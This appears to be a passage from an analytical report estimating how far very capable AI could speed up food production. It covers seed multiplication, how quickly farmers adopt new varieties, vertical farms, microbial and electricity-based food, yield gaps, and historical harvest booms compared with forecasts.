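A company can spend money to start multiplying seed earlier, though it can't make the crop ripen sooner. The first three seasons of multiplying wheat need only about 62 hectares in total for each candidate variety, so a company could multiply 20 candidates on some 1,250 hectares while the trials are still running, then sell the losers as ordinary grain. Only two seasons would remain once it had picked a winner, and growers of maize or spring wheat could fit both into one year by using both hemispheres. Sowing thinly also helps, because a wheat plant with more room grows more ears. If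 each grain sown yielded 100, wheat would need four seasons instead of five. Potato growers can save several seasons by multiplying plantlets in a laboratory first.

Multiplying seed during trials works well while trials last four or five years. If breeders cut trials to one or two years, seed multiplication could become the longest stage for crops such as wheat, and software would not eliminate it.

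### How long farmers take to switch

Hybrid maize is the classic case of fast adoption. In 1957, the economist Zvi Griliches showed that Iowa's farmers increased the share of their maize land planted with hybrids from 10% to 90% in about four years in the late 1930s. Hybrids yielded perhaps 15–20% more and needed no new machinery. Alabama did not reach 10% until the late 1940s, largely because seed companies bred for the rich Corn Belt market first. Griliches concluded that profit explained most of the differences in adoption speed.

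Individual farmers were more cautious than the state's curve suggests. The sociologists Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed farmers in two Iowa communities and found that, on average, they first used hybrid seed about nine years after hearing of it. Most began with a small plot and took several more seasons to switch all their maize to it.

Tractors spread far more slowly, from fewer than 4% of American farms in 1920 to about 23% in 1940 and roughly half in 1950. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argued in 2014 that farmers adopted tractors about as fast as was profitable. Early tractors worked poorly but kept improving, and horses remained competitive until farm wages rose.

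American farmers increased the share of soybean land planted with herbicide-tolerant varieties from 17% in 1997 to 68% in 2001. GM varieties now cover 80% of the world's cotton and 73% of its soybeans, according to *Modernizing and harmonizing regulatory data requirements for genetically modified crops*.

Most new varieties bring smaller gains, and farmers adopt them more slowly. The time since release of the varieties in farmers' fields measures this lag.

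| Crop and place | Age of varieties in use |
|---|---|
| Wheat, United States, 2019 | 9 years on average |
| Maize, Kenya, early 2010s, improved varieties only | 19 years on average |
| Maize, Kenya, early 2010s, all varieties | 30 years on average |
| Maize seed sales, Mexico, 2019 | 32% from varieties over 9 years old |
| Breeders' seed orders for fodder oats, India, 2019–2022 | 59% for varieties over 15 years old |

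The Kenyan figures come from *Varietal turn-over and their effect on yield and food security*, the Mexican ones from *Public-private partnerships for seed industry development in developing countries*, and the Indian ones from *Analyzing trends and future projections in fodder oats*. The age of the varieties farmers use can fall quickly when suppliers offer new ones. In India, varieties under five years old rose from 0.2% to 26% of oat seed orders in three years.

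The full delay also includes the 11.5 years of the typical breeding schedule, so wheat in an average American field comes from a cross made about 20 years earlier, and maize in an average Kenyan field from one made over 40 years earlier. Adoption accounts for somewhat under half of the delay for the wheat and nearly three-quarters for the maize, while official variety tests take two years or less. If breeders improve a crop by 1% a year, farmers who moved from 30-year-old varieties to nine-year-old ones would harvest about 23% more without any new science, though they could make this gain only once.

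### From research to productivity

Studies of farm research measure the delay between research spending and its effect on harvests as a whole. Alston, Pardey and two co-authors estimated in 2010 that a year's public research spending in the United States has its largest effect on productivity about 24 years later. Wallace Huffman and Robert Evenson assumed a shorter lag, with no benefits for two years, rising benefits for seven, peak benefits for six and declining benefits for twenty. The two peaks are about a decade apart, and it is hard to tell from the data which pattern is right because research spending rises and falls too smoothly.

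These lags are past averages and are weak evidence of the shortest possible delay. A few years of research, 11.5 years of breeding and nine years of adoption would roughly account for a peak at 24 years. If breeders and farmers moved faster, the peak would come sooner.

### Could AI shorten the human delays?

The optimistic case is strongest for delays that come from a lack of information. A farmer learns from one harvest a year, so a cautious one who tries a new variety on a tenth of the land, then on half, needs three seasons to switch completely. Software that pooled harvest data from thousands of similar fields could supply better evidence after one season. Farmers act on advice they trust, as the Telangana forecast trial showed. AI advisers could also reach people who have never met an agronomist, at almost no cost.

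AI should also speed up the paperwork. It could assemble a dossier, find the gaps before a regulator does and help the regulator read it. Seed Today's *Crop protection product development averages 11.4 years, study finds* (2026) reports that pesticide discovery has become more efficient, which leaves regulatory work as an obvious place to save time. But if AI lets companies invent more products and agencies review no faster, the queue will grow. Software also can't shorten a two-year feeding study unless regulators accept a substitute, and they have good reasons to demand strong evidence first.

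Cheaper machines would help farmers who have to borrow to buy them. But the tractor's history suggests that farmers may put off buying a machine if they expect a much better one in three years, and that low wages make any machine less attractive. If AI displaced office workers and some of them took farm jobs, farm wages could fall and mechanisation could slow.

Sceptics can point to obstacles that good advice does not remove. Farmers rent about 40% of American farmland, and a tenant with a one-year lease has little reason to pay for drainage that the next tenant will use. In Kenya, the economist Tavneet Suri found in 2011 that some of the farmers who would have gained most from hybrid maize did not grow it because getting seed and fertiliser cost too much. In Uganda, Tessa Bold and colleagues (2017) estimated that less than half of what shops sold as hybrid maize seed was genuine. Farmers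 there were right to distrust the seed, and an app that recommended hybrids would not have improved its quality.

None of these obstacles is physical, and several would ease in a country that was rapidly getting richer. Roads and bank credit can reach remote farms, and a cheap DNA test can expose fake seed. The obstacles would probably still take years to ease, because they depend on courts, banks and shopkeepers as well as farmers. Advice and paperwork look quicker to improve, and they matter more in rich countries, where the other obstacles are smaller.

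Faster breeding would give farmers a reason to adopt new varieties sooner. At 1% genetic gain a year, a nine-year-old variety yields about 9% less than the newest one, a gap many farmers hardly notice because weather also changes their yields. At 3% a year, it yields 23% less, a larger gap than the one that led Iowa farmers to switch to hybrid corn in four years.

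## Can food be produced without fields?

Growers can sow indoor crops in any month, and microbes in a tank can double their weight within hours. Food made this way would not depend on seasons or weather, and breeders could skip most of the years they spend testing varieties in different places. The photosynthesis ceiling would also matter less, because a building can hold many layers of plants on the same hectare. If factories could turn electricity into food, people could raise food output as fast as they could build factories and power stations.

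### Crops under lamps

A vertical farm grows plants in stacked trays under LED lamps, with dissolved nutrients instead of soil. Under long artificial days, wheat can ripen in 70 days, which allows five harvests a year. *Wheat yield potential in controlled-environment vertical farms* (Asseng, Guarin et al., 2020) uses yields measured in earlier growth-chamber experiments to calculate that a ten-layer farm could produce 700 tonnes of wheat per hectare of ground a year, and up to 1,940 tonnes under ideal conditions, compared with 3.2 tonnes from the average wheat field.

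Most of this gain comes from stacking and repeated harvests. Dividing 700 tonnes by ten layers and five harvests gives 14 tonnes per hectare per harvest in each layer, slightly less than the best irrigated field in the 2025 American wheat contest. The Berlin company Infarm later announced an indoor wheat yield of 117 tonnes per hectare of ground a year, about a sixth of the lower estimate.

Researchers are still learning how to grow wheat well indoors. Some have tried to speed up its development by replacing the 24-hour day with shorter cycles of light and dark. *A 6-hour light-dark cycle reduces photosynthesis and leaf greenness in spring wheat* attributes the effects named in its title to a build-up of nitrate. Crops that develop faster often yield less, both indoors and in fields, according to *The Impact of a Six-Hour Light–Dark Cycle on Wheat Ear Emergence*. *Positive impact of hydroponics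 and artificial light on yield and quality* reports that the grain's protein content tends to fall as field yields rise, and that nobody knows what happens at the very high yields expected indoors. According to TUM's *Indoor Vertical Farming*, Asseng's group is now testing wheat and soybeans in chambers near Munich and running a pilot soybean farm in Singapore.

Electricity is the main obstacle. Crandall, Harland-Dunaway and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Electro-agriculture* that grow lights lose 30–50% of their electricity as heat, so about 60% becomes light. Wheat can store at most 4.6% of the energy in sunlight but about 9.4% of the energy in lamplight, because lamps can be made to emit only the wavelengths plants use. About half of the plant is grain, so about 2.8% of the electricity would become food energy (0.6 × 0.094 × 0.5). Cooling, drying the air and pumping water reduce this share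 to roughly 2%. Real crops fall short of the ceiling, but growers can make up some of the difference by adding carbon dioxide, which suppresses photorespiration. With perfect plants and plenty of carbon dioxide, the share could reach about 5%.

At 2% efficiency, a kilogram of wheat takes about 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity. That electricity would cost about $7.40 at the 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Crandall and colleagues cite for large solar farms, while a kilogram of field wheat sells for about 20 cents. Asseng and colleagues also thought indoor wheat was unlikely to compete at current prices, because of the cost of lighting and buildings.

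Solar power for the lamps also takes up land. An American solar farm generates roughly 1,000 megawatt-hours per hectare a year, enough to grow five tonnes of wheat indoors, which is only a little more than a hectare of ordinary wheat field produces. The ten-layer building would need about 140 hectares of panels. The panels could stand in a desert, though, and nuclear plants need far less land.

### Why vertical farms grew lettuce, and why many closed

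Commercial vertical farms mostly grow leafy vegetables, which ripen in about a month and sell for much more per kilogram than grain. *Plant Beneficial Bacteria and Their Potential Applications in Vertical Farming Systems* cites yearly yields of 100–200 kilograms per square metre, compared with 2 kilograms in fields. Growing a kilogram of lettuce takes 10–18 kilowatt-hours of electricity, according to Move the Needle's *Whatever happened to the vertical farming revolution?* (2026). That kilogram contains about 150 kilocalories, so 1–2% of the electricity becomes food energy, about the same as the estimate for wheat. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.00 to $1.80, which some shoppers will pay for fresh leaves.

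Even so, many of the largest vertical farming companies failed. Infarm withdrew from several European markets, and its Dutch subsidiary went bankrupt in 2023. Bowery Farming closed in 2024 after raising more than $700 million. Plenty entered bankruptcy protection in March 2025 and emerged two months later with a focus on strawberries. AeroFarms also went through bankruptcy, and a unit of the investment firm Palm Ventures took it over in June 2026 (Bhowmik 2026, *AeroFarms gets new owner with former Kraft Heinz exec as CEO*). In August, Ohio's 80 Acres Farms began closing because it could not raise enough capital (Weingartner 2026, *Tri-State vertical farming pioneer to shut down*). It then filed for liquidation, listing assets and debts of $100–500 million each (Law360, *Urban Farm Startup 80 Acres Files Ch. 7 With $100M-Plus Debt*).

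Move the Needle blames the failures on electricity prices, expensive automated buildings and the end of cheap investment. Because the plants grew well, the failures are weak evidence about what would happen if energy were much cheaper. They do strongly suggest that today's technology cannot compete on staple crops, since it struggled to make money even from a product that sells for many times the price of wheat.

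Greenhouses avoid most electric lighting by using sunlight. *Opportunities to produce food from substantially less land* reports that greenhouse tomatoes can yield over 500 tonnes per hectare, at least 15 times as much as outdoor ones. Tomatoes are mostly water, however, so this yield provides only about twice as many calories per hectare as an American maize field.

### Microbes fed on sugar

Yeast, fungi and bacteria can make protein much faster than any animal. In a sterile tank they double every few hours on sugar, ammonia and minerals, while pumps blow in air and cooling pipes carry away heat. The British brand Quorn has sold food made from a tank-grown fungus since 1985 and can produce tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Other companies give microbes the genes for particular proteins, and cheesemakers already get most of their rennet, the enzyme that curdles milk, from such microbes.

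Microbes can make protein from sugar, but the sugar comes from fields. They turn about half its weight into dry cells. A hectare of American maize provides nearly 8 tonnes of sugar once a factory has broken down its starch, enough for about 4 tonnes of microbes containing 1.8 tonnes of protein. A hectare of soybeans provides about 1.2 tonnes of protein. Switching from soybeans to sugar-fed microbes would raise protein per hectare by about half, and the gain over meat would be far larger. The microbes keep only about half of the sugar's calories, so they can replace meat, milk and beans but not staple crops.

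Aerating and cooling the microbes takes very roughly one or two kilowatt-hours per kilogram of dry microbes, and drying takes several more as heat. Sugar costs more than this energy. At about 35 cents a kilogram, it adds around $1.60 to the cost of each kilogram of protein, more than twice the price of the protein in soybean meal. New companies have struggled to sell at such costs. Meati Foods, which grew fungal roots as a meat substitute, has stopped operating, and two other companies have bought its equipment, according to Framtiden's *米Ayana Bioが旧Meati Foodsの資産を取得、インドで植物細胞の培養技術拡大へ* (2026).

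*The future potential of controlled environment agriculture* also assesses indoor mushrooms, fish, insects and cultured meat. These all need feed, so they too depend on fields unless their feed can be made using electricity.

### Microbes fed on hydrogen

Some bacteria live on hydrogen instead of sugar. A factory splits water with electricity, then bubbles the hydrogen into a tank with carbon dioxide, oxygen and ammonia. The bacteria get their energy by combining hydrogen with oxygen and build their cells from the carbon dioxide. Workers draw off the liquid continuously and dry the cells into a protein-rich powder.

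The Finnish company Solar Foods sells such a powder, Solein. Its Factory 01 opened in April 2024 and has one 20,000-litre tank, according to Protein Production Technology, a trade publication. Solar Foods (2025) announced that the tank had reached an output of one gram per litre per hour, enough for 160 tonnes a year, and compared the tank's daily protein output to that of a 300-cow dairy farm. Each cubic metre of tank therefore makes about 8 tonnes a year, which is more than two hectares of American soybeans yield.

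The company also reported that the process uses 2.7 molecules of oxygen for each molecule of carbon dioxide, which allows a rough estimate of the energy needed:

1. Combining 2.7 oxygen molecules with hydrogen uses 5.4 hydrogen molecules.
2. Turning the carbon dioxide into cell material uses about 2.1 more, for a total of 7.5.
3. This works out at about 0.6 kilograms of hydrogen per kilogram of powder.
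4. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes about 53 kilowatt-hours, so a kilogram of powder takes about 32.

Making a kilogram of the bacterial powder takes 32 kilowatt-hours of electricity, before counting stirring, cooling and drying. The powder contains about 3,900 kilocalories, or 4.5 kilowatt-hours, so about 14% of the electricity becomes food energy. Laboratory cultures of similar bacteria have needed only about 1.5 oxygen molecules for each carbon dioxide molecule, which would raise the share to about 20%. Even at 32 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, a hectare of solar panels could power the production of 31 tonnes of powder a year, while a hectare of American soybeans yields about 3.6 tonnes.

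Solar Foods plans a much larger Factory 02, with a first phase in 2028. VegOut, a food website, reports a planned capacity of 12,800 tonnes a year and a target cost of €4.30–5.20 per kilogram of protein. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for the hydrogen would make up 40–50% of that cost. The target is roughly seven times the price of the protein in soybean meal, so the company is starting with sports nutrition, where Solein competes with whey, a much more expensive dairy protein.

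The business is still tiny. Solar Foods' *Half-year report January–June 2026* (2026) shows revenue of €0.1 million and a loss of €7.4 million. Finland's government has granted €77.8 million in aid and loans on the condition that the company decides to build Factory 02 and finds the rest of the money. Consumers in Singapore and the United States can already buy products with Solein. The EU's food safety authority has judged Solein safe under the proposed uses, the first such opinion for a food made by gas fermentation, according to FoodBev Media's *Solar Foods receives positive EFSA scientific opinion for novel air protein ingredient*. In *Solar Foods receive EFSA positive opinion*, Solar Foods investor Agronomics expects final approval to take another seven to nine months.

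### Plants fed on acetate

Crandall and colleagues propose feeding crops acetate, a less acidic form of the acid in vinegar, in the dark. One electrolyser, a device that drives chemical reactions with electricity, would turn carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, and another would turn the carbon monoxide into acetate. Plants would take up the acetate through their roots and use it for both energy and carbon.

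Adult crops grow poorly on acetate. When they break it down for energy, both of its carbon atoms leave as carbon dioxide, so none is left to build leaves or grain. Germinating seeds avoid this loss through a set of reactions called the glyoxylate cycle, which lets them build tissue from stored oil. The cycle shuts down once the plant starts to photosynthesise, so engineers would have to switch it back on. Yeast, mushrooms and some algae already grow on acetate. Crandall and colleagues report preliminary success with lettuce, rice, canola, peppers and tomatoes, but give no harvest times. They consider the technology too immature for accurate cost estimates, and doubt that it can compete with staple crops soon.

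They estimate that 39% of the electricity ends up in acetate and 42% of the energy in the acetate ends up in living matter. Together these put 16% of the electricity into living matter, or 8% into grain, since half the plant is inedible. The 39% may be too high, because the same paper gives a figure of 61.4 kilojoules of electricity per gram of acetate, and a gram of acetate contains only 14.6 kilojoules. That is an efficiency of 24%, which would leave about 5% for grain. Better electrolysers and plants could raise the overall figure to 22%, before subtracting inedible parts.

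Crandall and colleagues calculate that the United States could feed itself with 88% less farmland, but they assume that people would stop eating ordinary animal products, which alone would save 76%. They estimate that the electricity needed would be 19,600 terawatt-hours a year, about five times current American use. This is too high because they treat the fresh weight of food as dry weight, and so count about four times as much food as people need. At 5–8% efficiency, providing 2,500 kilocalories a day to every American would take about 4,300–7,100 terawatt-hours a year, or one to two times current use.

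### Electricity for eight billion people

At 2,500 kilocalories per person, eight billion people eat 20 trillion kilocalories a day. With 4,184 joules in a kilocalorie and 86,400 seconds in a day, this is a steady flow of about 0.97 terawatts. Dividing this by the efficiency of each method gives the electricity needed. The world's power stations now produce about 3.6 terawatts on average. The last column uses the solar price of 3.7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

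| Method | Share of electricity that becomes food | Power for 8 billion people, terawatts | Multiple of world electricity output | Electricity cost per person per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat or lettuce under lamps | 2% | 48 | 13 | $5.38 |
| Grain on acetate, lower estimate | 5% | 19 | 5 | $2.15 |
| Grain on acetate, higher estimate | 8% | 12 | 3 | $1.34 |
| Microbes on hydrogen, Factory 01 | 14% | 7 | 2 | $0.77 |
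| Microbes on hydrogen, best laboratory cultures | 20% | 5 | 1.3 | $0.54 |

Feeding everyone with crops grown under lamps would take more than twice the energy that people now get from all sources. If 20% of the electricity became food energy, feeding people would take 14.5 kilowatt-hours per person per day, less than half of the electricity that the United States uses per person. Solar panels to supply that for everyone would cover about 42 million hectares, roughly the area of California, compared with 1.6 billion hectares of cropland today. A day's calories would cost 54 cents, compared with about 11 cents for the same calories from maize at the farm. That is expensive for the world's poor but cheap for people in rich countries.

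Nobody could live on hydrogen-fed bacteria alone. They consist mostly of protein, which normally provides 10–15% of people's calories. They also contain a lot of RNA, which the body turns into uric acid, so people can safely eat only limited amounts unless the manufacturer removes some of the RNA. Still, the bacteria could replace meat, dairy protein and the soybean meal that farmers feed to animals, which would free a great deal of land.

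Replacing bread, rice and cooking oil would take other methods. Framtiden's *ノボ ノルディスク財団の支援を受けるReact Foods、ガス発酵の実証に向け大学研究からスピンアウト* (2026) describes a Danish company that plans to turn carbon dioxide and hydrogen into yeast in two fermentation steps, but yeast, too, is mainly a source of protein. In 2021, Tao Cai and colleagues in China made starch from carbon dioxide and hydrogen with enzymes in a laboratory, and German chemists made edible fat from coal in the 1930s and 1940s. Neither method supplies food in bulk today, so the 20% row is an estimate of what a whole diet might take if starch and fat could match the best protein.

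Factories would still need mined phosphate and potash, but they would waste less than fields do because they can recycle their water. They would also need carbon dioxide. Capturing it from the chimneys of other factories adds about 1% to the energy needed to make acetate, while capturing it from the open air adds 17.5%.

### How fast energy and capital could grow

Making food without fields replaces the limits of land and season with limits of energy and capital, which people can expand. World solar output has doubled roughly every three years and averaged about 0.3 terawatts in 2025. At that pace, solar farms could supply food production with 4.8 terawatts in about 12 years and 48 terawatts in about 22, if factories could make panels fast enough and all the power went to food. If total electricity output grew by 30% a year, it would exceed today's level by 4.8 terawatts in a little over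 three years and by 48 in about ten. An automated economy might build power plants that quickly, but its other industries would also need electricity.

Solar farms cost roughly $3,500 per kilowatt of average output, so 4.8 terawatts would cost about $17 trillion, or seven months of the world's current investment in all buildings and equipment. The 48 terawatts for lamps would cost about $170 trillion. Both figures exclude batteries, electrolysers and the food factories.

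At first, building the factories would probably take longer than building the power supply. At full capacity, Factory 02 could supply all the protein for about 440,000 people, so supplying everyone's protein would take around 18,000 factories of that size. Going from one factory to 18,000 would take 14 years if the number doubled every year, or more than 40 if it doubled every three years, as solar output does. Solar Foods will have needed at least four years to go from its first factory to its second, but copies of a proven design should be quicker to build, and companies could build many at once.

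AI could shorten research on microbial food more easily than research on field crops. A test in a tank takes days instead of a season, and conditions are nearly the same in every tank, so developers do not need to test a microbe through several years of weather. Factory 01 improved from 0.8 to 1 gram per litre per hour, while the company's smaller pilot plant has reached 1.6. But microbes often perform worse in large tanks, where it is harder to mix in gas and remove heat, so developers still have to build and run large tanks to see how well a microbe performs. Until such factories can make staple foods cheaply, most additional food will have to come from fields.

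## How fast could food output grow with very capable AI?

Suppose AI matches the best human experts in every field and robots become cheap enough for ordinary farms, but crops and animals still grow at their natural pace. Farmers could harvest more by closing yield gaps, sowing more often or on more land, and planting better varieties. People could also get more food from the same harvest by wasting less and feeding less grain to animals. We can estimate growth over the next ten years by putting a number on each of these changes, then test the estimate against the fastest harvest booms on record.

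### Closing yield gaps

Across 52 crops, the world's farmland produces roughly half of what it could under good management, according to Wikifarmer, which draws on a 2025 assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the research institute IIASA. The gap varies widely by region. FAO's *The State of the World's Land and Water Resources* (2025) puts rainfed crops in sub-Saharan Africa at 24% of their attainable yield, while *Future projections of European maize yields using AquaCrop* cites an estimate of 90% for cereals in western Europe. On the irrigated Nebraska maize fields that Rizzo and colleagues studied, farmers averaged 13.2 of a possible 15.7 tonnes per hectare.

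| Place and crops | Farm yield as a share of potential |
|---|---|
| World, 52 crops | About 50% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, rainfed crops | 24% |
| Africa, cereals | About 33% |
| Some eastern European countries, cereals | 30% |
| Western Europe, cereals | 90% |
| Nebraska, irrigated maize, 2005–2018 | 84% |

These figures are only roughly comparable because FAO's benchmark, unlike the Nebraska one, allows for poor soils and steep slopes. Researchers usually treat 80% of potential as the practical limit, since the value of the last tonnes doesn't justify the extra fertiliser and pollution.

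If the world's farmers moved from 50% to 80% of potential yield, they would harvest 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 times as much. Spread over ten seasons, that is growth of 4.8% a year (1.6^(1/10) = 1.048). The same gain would be 9.9% a year over five seasons and 2.4% over twenty. Growth from this source would end once farmers reached 80%.

AI could supply much of the missing knowledge, such as which nutrient a field lacks or which insect is eating the leaves. Robots could weed on time, which smallholders often cannot manage by hand. But FAO's *The State of Food and Agriculture 2025* (2025) traces Africa's yield gaps largely to limited use of modern inputs and machinery, a lack of locally adapted technology, and markets that work poorly. Better advice would help with only some of these causes.

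In ten African countries, cereal fields receive 24 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare from fertiliser, manure and the air combined, according to *Prospects for cereal self-sufficiency in sub-Saharan Africa* (van Ittersum, Alimagham and colleagues, 2025). For those countries to feed themselves in 2050 without ploughing more land, their fields would need at least 75 kilograms per hectare, which would bring yields to only half of their potential. That comes to about 4.5 million tonnes a year, while the world already uses about 110 million tonnes of nitrogen fertiliser. Making enough nitrogen is therefore easy, but getting it to remote farms at a price the harvest will repay is hard.

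Cheaper fertiliser would raise harvests in low-income countries only modestly. OECD-FAO's *Agricultural and food markets*, a chapter of the two organisations' 2026 outlook, models a scenario in which conflict in the Middle East keeps energy expensive. In that scenario, fertiliser prices in 2026 are 29% above the baseline, farmers in low-income countries use 5.1% less fertiliser, and their cereal harvests fall by 2.3%. If these farmers responded about as strongly to falling prices as to rising ones, halving the price would raise their fertiliser use by perhaps 10–15% and their harvests by 4–7%. Tripling fertiliser use would also require roads, credit and reliable buyers for the grain.

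Raising cereal yields in those ten African countries from 1.5 tonnes per hectare to 80% of potential, about 5.1 tonnes, would more than triple their harvest but add only about 220 million tonnes, or 7%, to the world's cereal output. Most of a 60% global gain would have to come from Asia, Latin America and eastern Europe.

### More harvests and more land

According to FAO, farmers worldwide increased the number of harvests per hectare of arable land by 26% between 1964 and 2023, or about 4% per decade. Robots could speed this up. On many farms, a week or two passes between harvesting one crop and sowing the next because the same people and machines have to do both. A large robot fleet could do both in a day, and in some places the time saved, or more irrigation, would allow another crop.

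New land would add less, because much of the suitable land is forest or pasture. FAO reports that the world's cropland grew by 78 million hectares, or 5%, between 2001 and 2023. A reasonable middle estimate for ten years of capable AI is that extra harvests add 8% to food output and new land adds 5%. Cropland would then have to expand as much in one decade as it did in the past two.

### Better varieties

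For the first several years, farmers would sow varieties that breeders had started developing before the new AI arrived. Breeders could shorten the wait for a new variety from eleven or twelve years to about five, and under optimistic assumptions they could triple the yearly genetic gain to about 3%. If varieties added 0.5% a year for six years and 3% a year for the next four, yields would rise by 16% over the decade, and most of the benefit would come later.

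There is reason to doubt the 3% forecast. Rizzo and colleagues note that actual gains fell well short of plant scientists' earlier predictions of 2–3.6% a year from biotechnology. They estimate that genetics raised the yield potential of Nebraska's irrigated maize by just 0.17% a year. AI that matches the best experts would know far more than the breeders of the 1990s, but it would still have to wait for crops to grow each field season.

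### Less waste and less feed

FAO estimates that about 13% of food is lost between the harvest and the shop, and the UN Environment Programme estimates that shops, restaurants and households waste about 19% of what reaches them. Cutting both by a quarter would provide about 10% more food to eat, and halving them would provide about 20% more. Cold storage and better transport would achieve much of this reduction in poorer countries. In rich countries, waste depends more on shoppers' habits and retailers' standards for how food looks, which change slowly.

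Feeding less grain to animals has more potential. In 2013 Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated that 36% of the calories in the world's crops go to animals, and that only 12% of those calories come back as meat, milk and eggs. Another 55% go to people directly, so 100 calories of crops provide about 59 calories of food, 55 directly and 4.3 through animals. If people ate a quarter of the feed crops themselves, the total would rise to 67, a gain of 13%.

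But diets are moving the other way. OECD-FAO projects that livestock production will grow by 15.1% over the coming decade and crop production by 12.5%, because people in middle-income countries can afford more meat. AI that made people richer would probably strengthen this trend, unless factory-grown protein became cheap enough to replace much of the meat. The middle case therefore assumes no change in diet.

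### Adding up the parts

The gains multiply because better varieties on well-fertilised fields also raise the yield of any extra harvest. The slow case roughly continues the growth of recent decades. The fast case assumes that farmers everywhere reach 80% of potential yield within ten seasons and that every other source of growth also goes well.

| Gain over ten years | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
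| Closing yield gaps (share of potential reached) | ×1.10 (55%) | ×1.30 (65%) | ×1.60 (80%) |
| More harvests per year | ×1.04 | ×1.08 | ×1.15 |
| More land | ×1.02 | ×1.05 | ×1.10 |
| Better varieties | ×1.05 | ×1.16 | ×1.22 |
| **Total harvest** | **×1.23** | **×1.71** | **×2.47** |
| Harvest growth per year | 2.1% | 5.5% | 9.5% |
| Less waste and less feed | ×1.00 | ×1.10 | ×1.36 |
| **Food for people** | **×1.23** | **×1.88** | **×3.36** |
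| Food growth per year | 2.1% | 6.5% | 12.9% |

These multipliers are judgements, and other values would also be reasonable. But even in the fast case, output rises far less than the nearly fourteenfold increase that explosive growth would bring. By the tenth year, farmers would have closed the yield gaps and harvest growth would fall to about 4% a year, most of it from varieties improving by 3.6% a year.

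Harvest growth depends most on how quickly farmers close yield gaps. With every other assumption at its middle value, harvests would grow by 3.8% a year if farmers reached 55% of potential yields and by 7.7% if they reached 80%. Changing the assumption about crop varieties moves growth only between 4.5% and 6.0%, and the assumptions about land and extra harvests matter even less. The estimate therefore depends less on how good the AI is at biology than on how quickly fertiliser, machines and credit reach the farms with the most to gain.

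### The fastest harvest booms

The obvious comparison is the Green Revolution of the 1960s, when farmers in poorer countries adopted short varieties of wheat and rice that responded well to fertiliser. According to FAO, world cereal yields rose by 55% between 1964 and 1983, or about 2.3% a year. They have risen by only about 25% in each twenty-year period since. Some countries did much better for a while, as the national statistics for Mexico, India, Brazil and China in the table show.

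| Episode | Growth per year | Duration | What it took besides seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat harvest, Mexico, 1944–1963 | About 10% | 19 years | Irrigation, fertiliser, guaranteed prices |
| Wheat harvest, India, 1964/65–1971/72 | About 11.5% | 7 years | Wells, fertiliser, guaranteed prices, land from other crops |
| All grain, India, same years | About 2.4% | 7 years | |
| Soybean harvest, Brazil, 1970–1980 | About 26% | 10 years | Nearly seven times as much land, high world prices |
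| All farm output, China, 1978–1984 | About 7.7% | 6 years | Family farming, higher prices, more fertiliser |
| Cereal harvest, five countries in eastern and southern Africa, 2010–2020 | 4.8% | 10 years | More fertiliser, especially in Ethiopia |

The new seeds behind India's wheat boom depended heavily on other inputs. The government imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966, but farmers also more than tripled their use of fertiliser between 1965/66 and 1971/72, and those in Punjab drilled thousands of wells. Yields rose by about 6% a year, and the rest of the growth in output came from planting wheat on more land. The harvest then fell and did not pass its 1972 level until 1976, as droughts struck and soaring oil prices made fertiliser much more expensive.

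Brazil's soybean output came close to explosive growth for a decade. But it started from a tiny base and expanded onto pasture, newly cleared land and land used for other crops, so not all crops could grow this way at once. India's total grain harvest grew by only about 2.4% a year while its wheat harvest doubled.

China is the best comparison for a whole food system. After 1978 the government let households farm their own plots and paid them more for their crops. The economist Justin Yifu Lin credited the return to family farming with nearly half of the growth in crop output. Grain output grew by almost 5% a year, and total farm output grew faster because farmers switched to more valuable products. The boom ended when the one-off gain from the reform ran out, and the grain harvest took about five years to pass its 1984 peak.

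A large country has matched the middle case of 5.5% for a few years, but the world as a whole has never come close. Countries rarely reform their farming together. AI could let many improve at once, since expert advice would reach them all at about the same time. The fast case seems unlikely because the whole world would have to increase food output faster for a decade than China did in its best six years.

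### What forecasters expect

Amodei hopes for an AI-driven "second Green Revolution" that would help poor countries catch up, but gives no figure for food output. He is less confident about AI speeding up economic growth in poor countries than about it speeding up biology, because laws, habits and corruption get in the way. His "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of AI-accelerated technology. Farming makes up about a fifth of GDP in low-income countries, so if farm output grew at the middle estimate of 5.5%, the rest of the economy would have to grow by nearly 24% for the total to reach 20%.

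Amodei describes the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias as careful thinkers who have raised the opposite worry, that real-world data and social factors could leave even superhuman intelligence with little to add. Farming partly supports this view. The knowledge needed to double African yields has existed for decades, and *Overcoming barriers to sustainable agricultural intensification* lists insecure land rights and poor access to resources among the conditions that keep yields low. Ethiopia is evidence against the strongest version of the view. Van Ittersum and colleagues report that its cereal yields rose by 83 kilograms per hectare a year between 2010 and 2020, while the ten countries together average a gain of 20 kilograms and would need 58 to become self-sufficient by 2050.

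Institutional forecasts are much lower than any of the AI scenarios. OECD-FAO expects the value of world farm and fish production to rise by 13.3% by 2035, or about 1.3% a year. *What do we know about the future of food demand* (Cenacchi, Sulser and Mishra) reports an increase of more than 40% between 2020 and 2050, or a little over 1% a year, from a model by the food policy institute IFPRI. These forecasts assume something close to business as usual. The OECD-FAO baseline keeps current policies and assumes income per person grows by 1.6% in 2026, so it leaves out transformative AI. It also forecasts how much food people will buy rather than how much farmers could grow if they had to.

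Reports on AI in agriculture are more enthusiastic and less specific. The World Bank's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Agricultural Transformation* uses 60 case studies to argue that AI can raise farm productivity, especially for small producers. Swanson, Curtis and colleagues (2026) write in *Crop Optimization*, a Google.org-funded report from the think tank CSIS, that AI greatly shortens the decade or more that a new variety takes to reach farmers, but they do not estimate how much more food would result. No institution seems to have published a numerical forecast of AI's effect on world farm output, which would be useful because it could be tested against actual harvests.

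### Land, labour and cost

If farmers could grow 71% more food but people wanted only 13% more, most of the gain would be savings in land, labour and money. In the middle case, annual yields per hectare of existing cropland would be about 63% higher. Meeting the OECD-FAO forecast would then take 1.13 ÷ 1.63, or about 70%, of today's cropland. Farmers could return about 490 million hectares to forest or grassland, an area about one and a half times the size of India.

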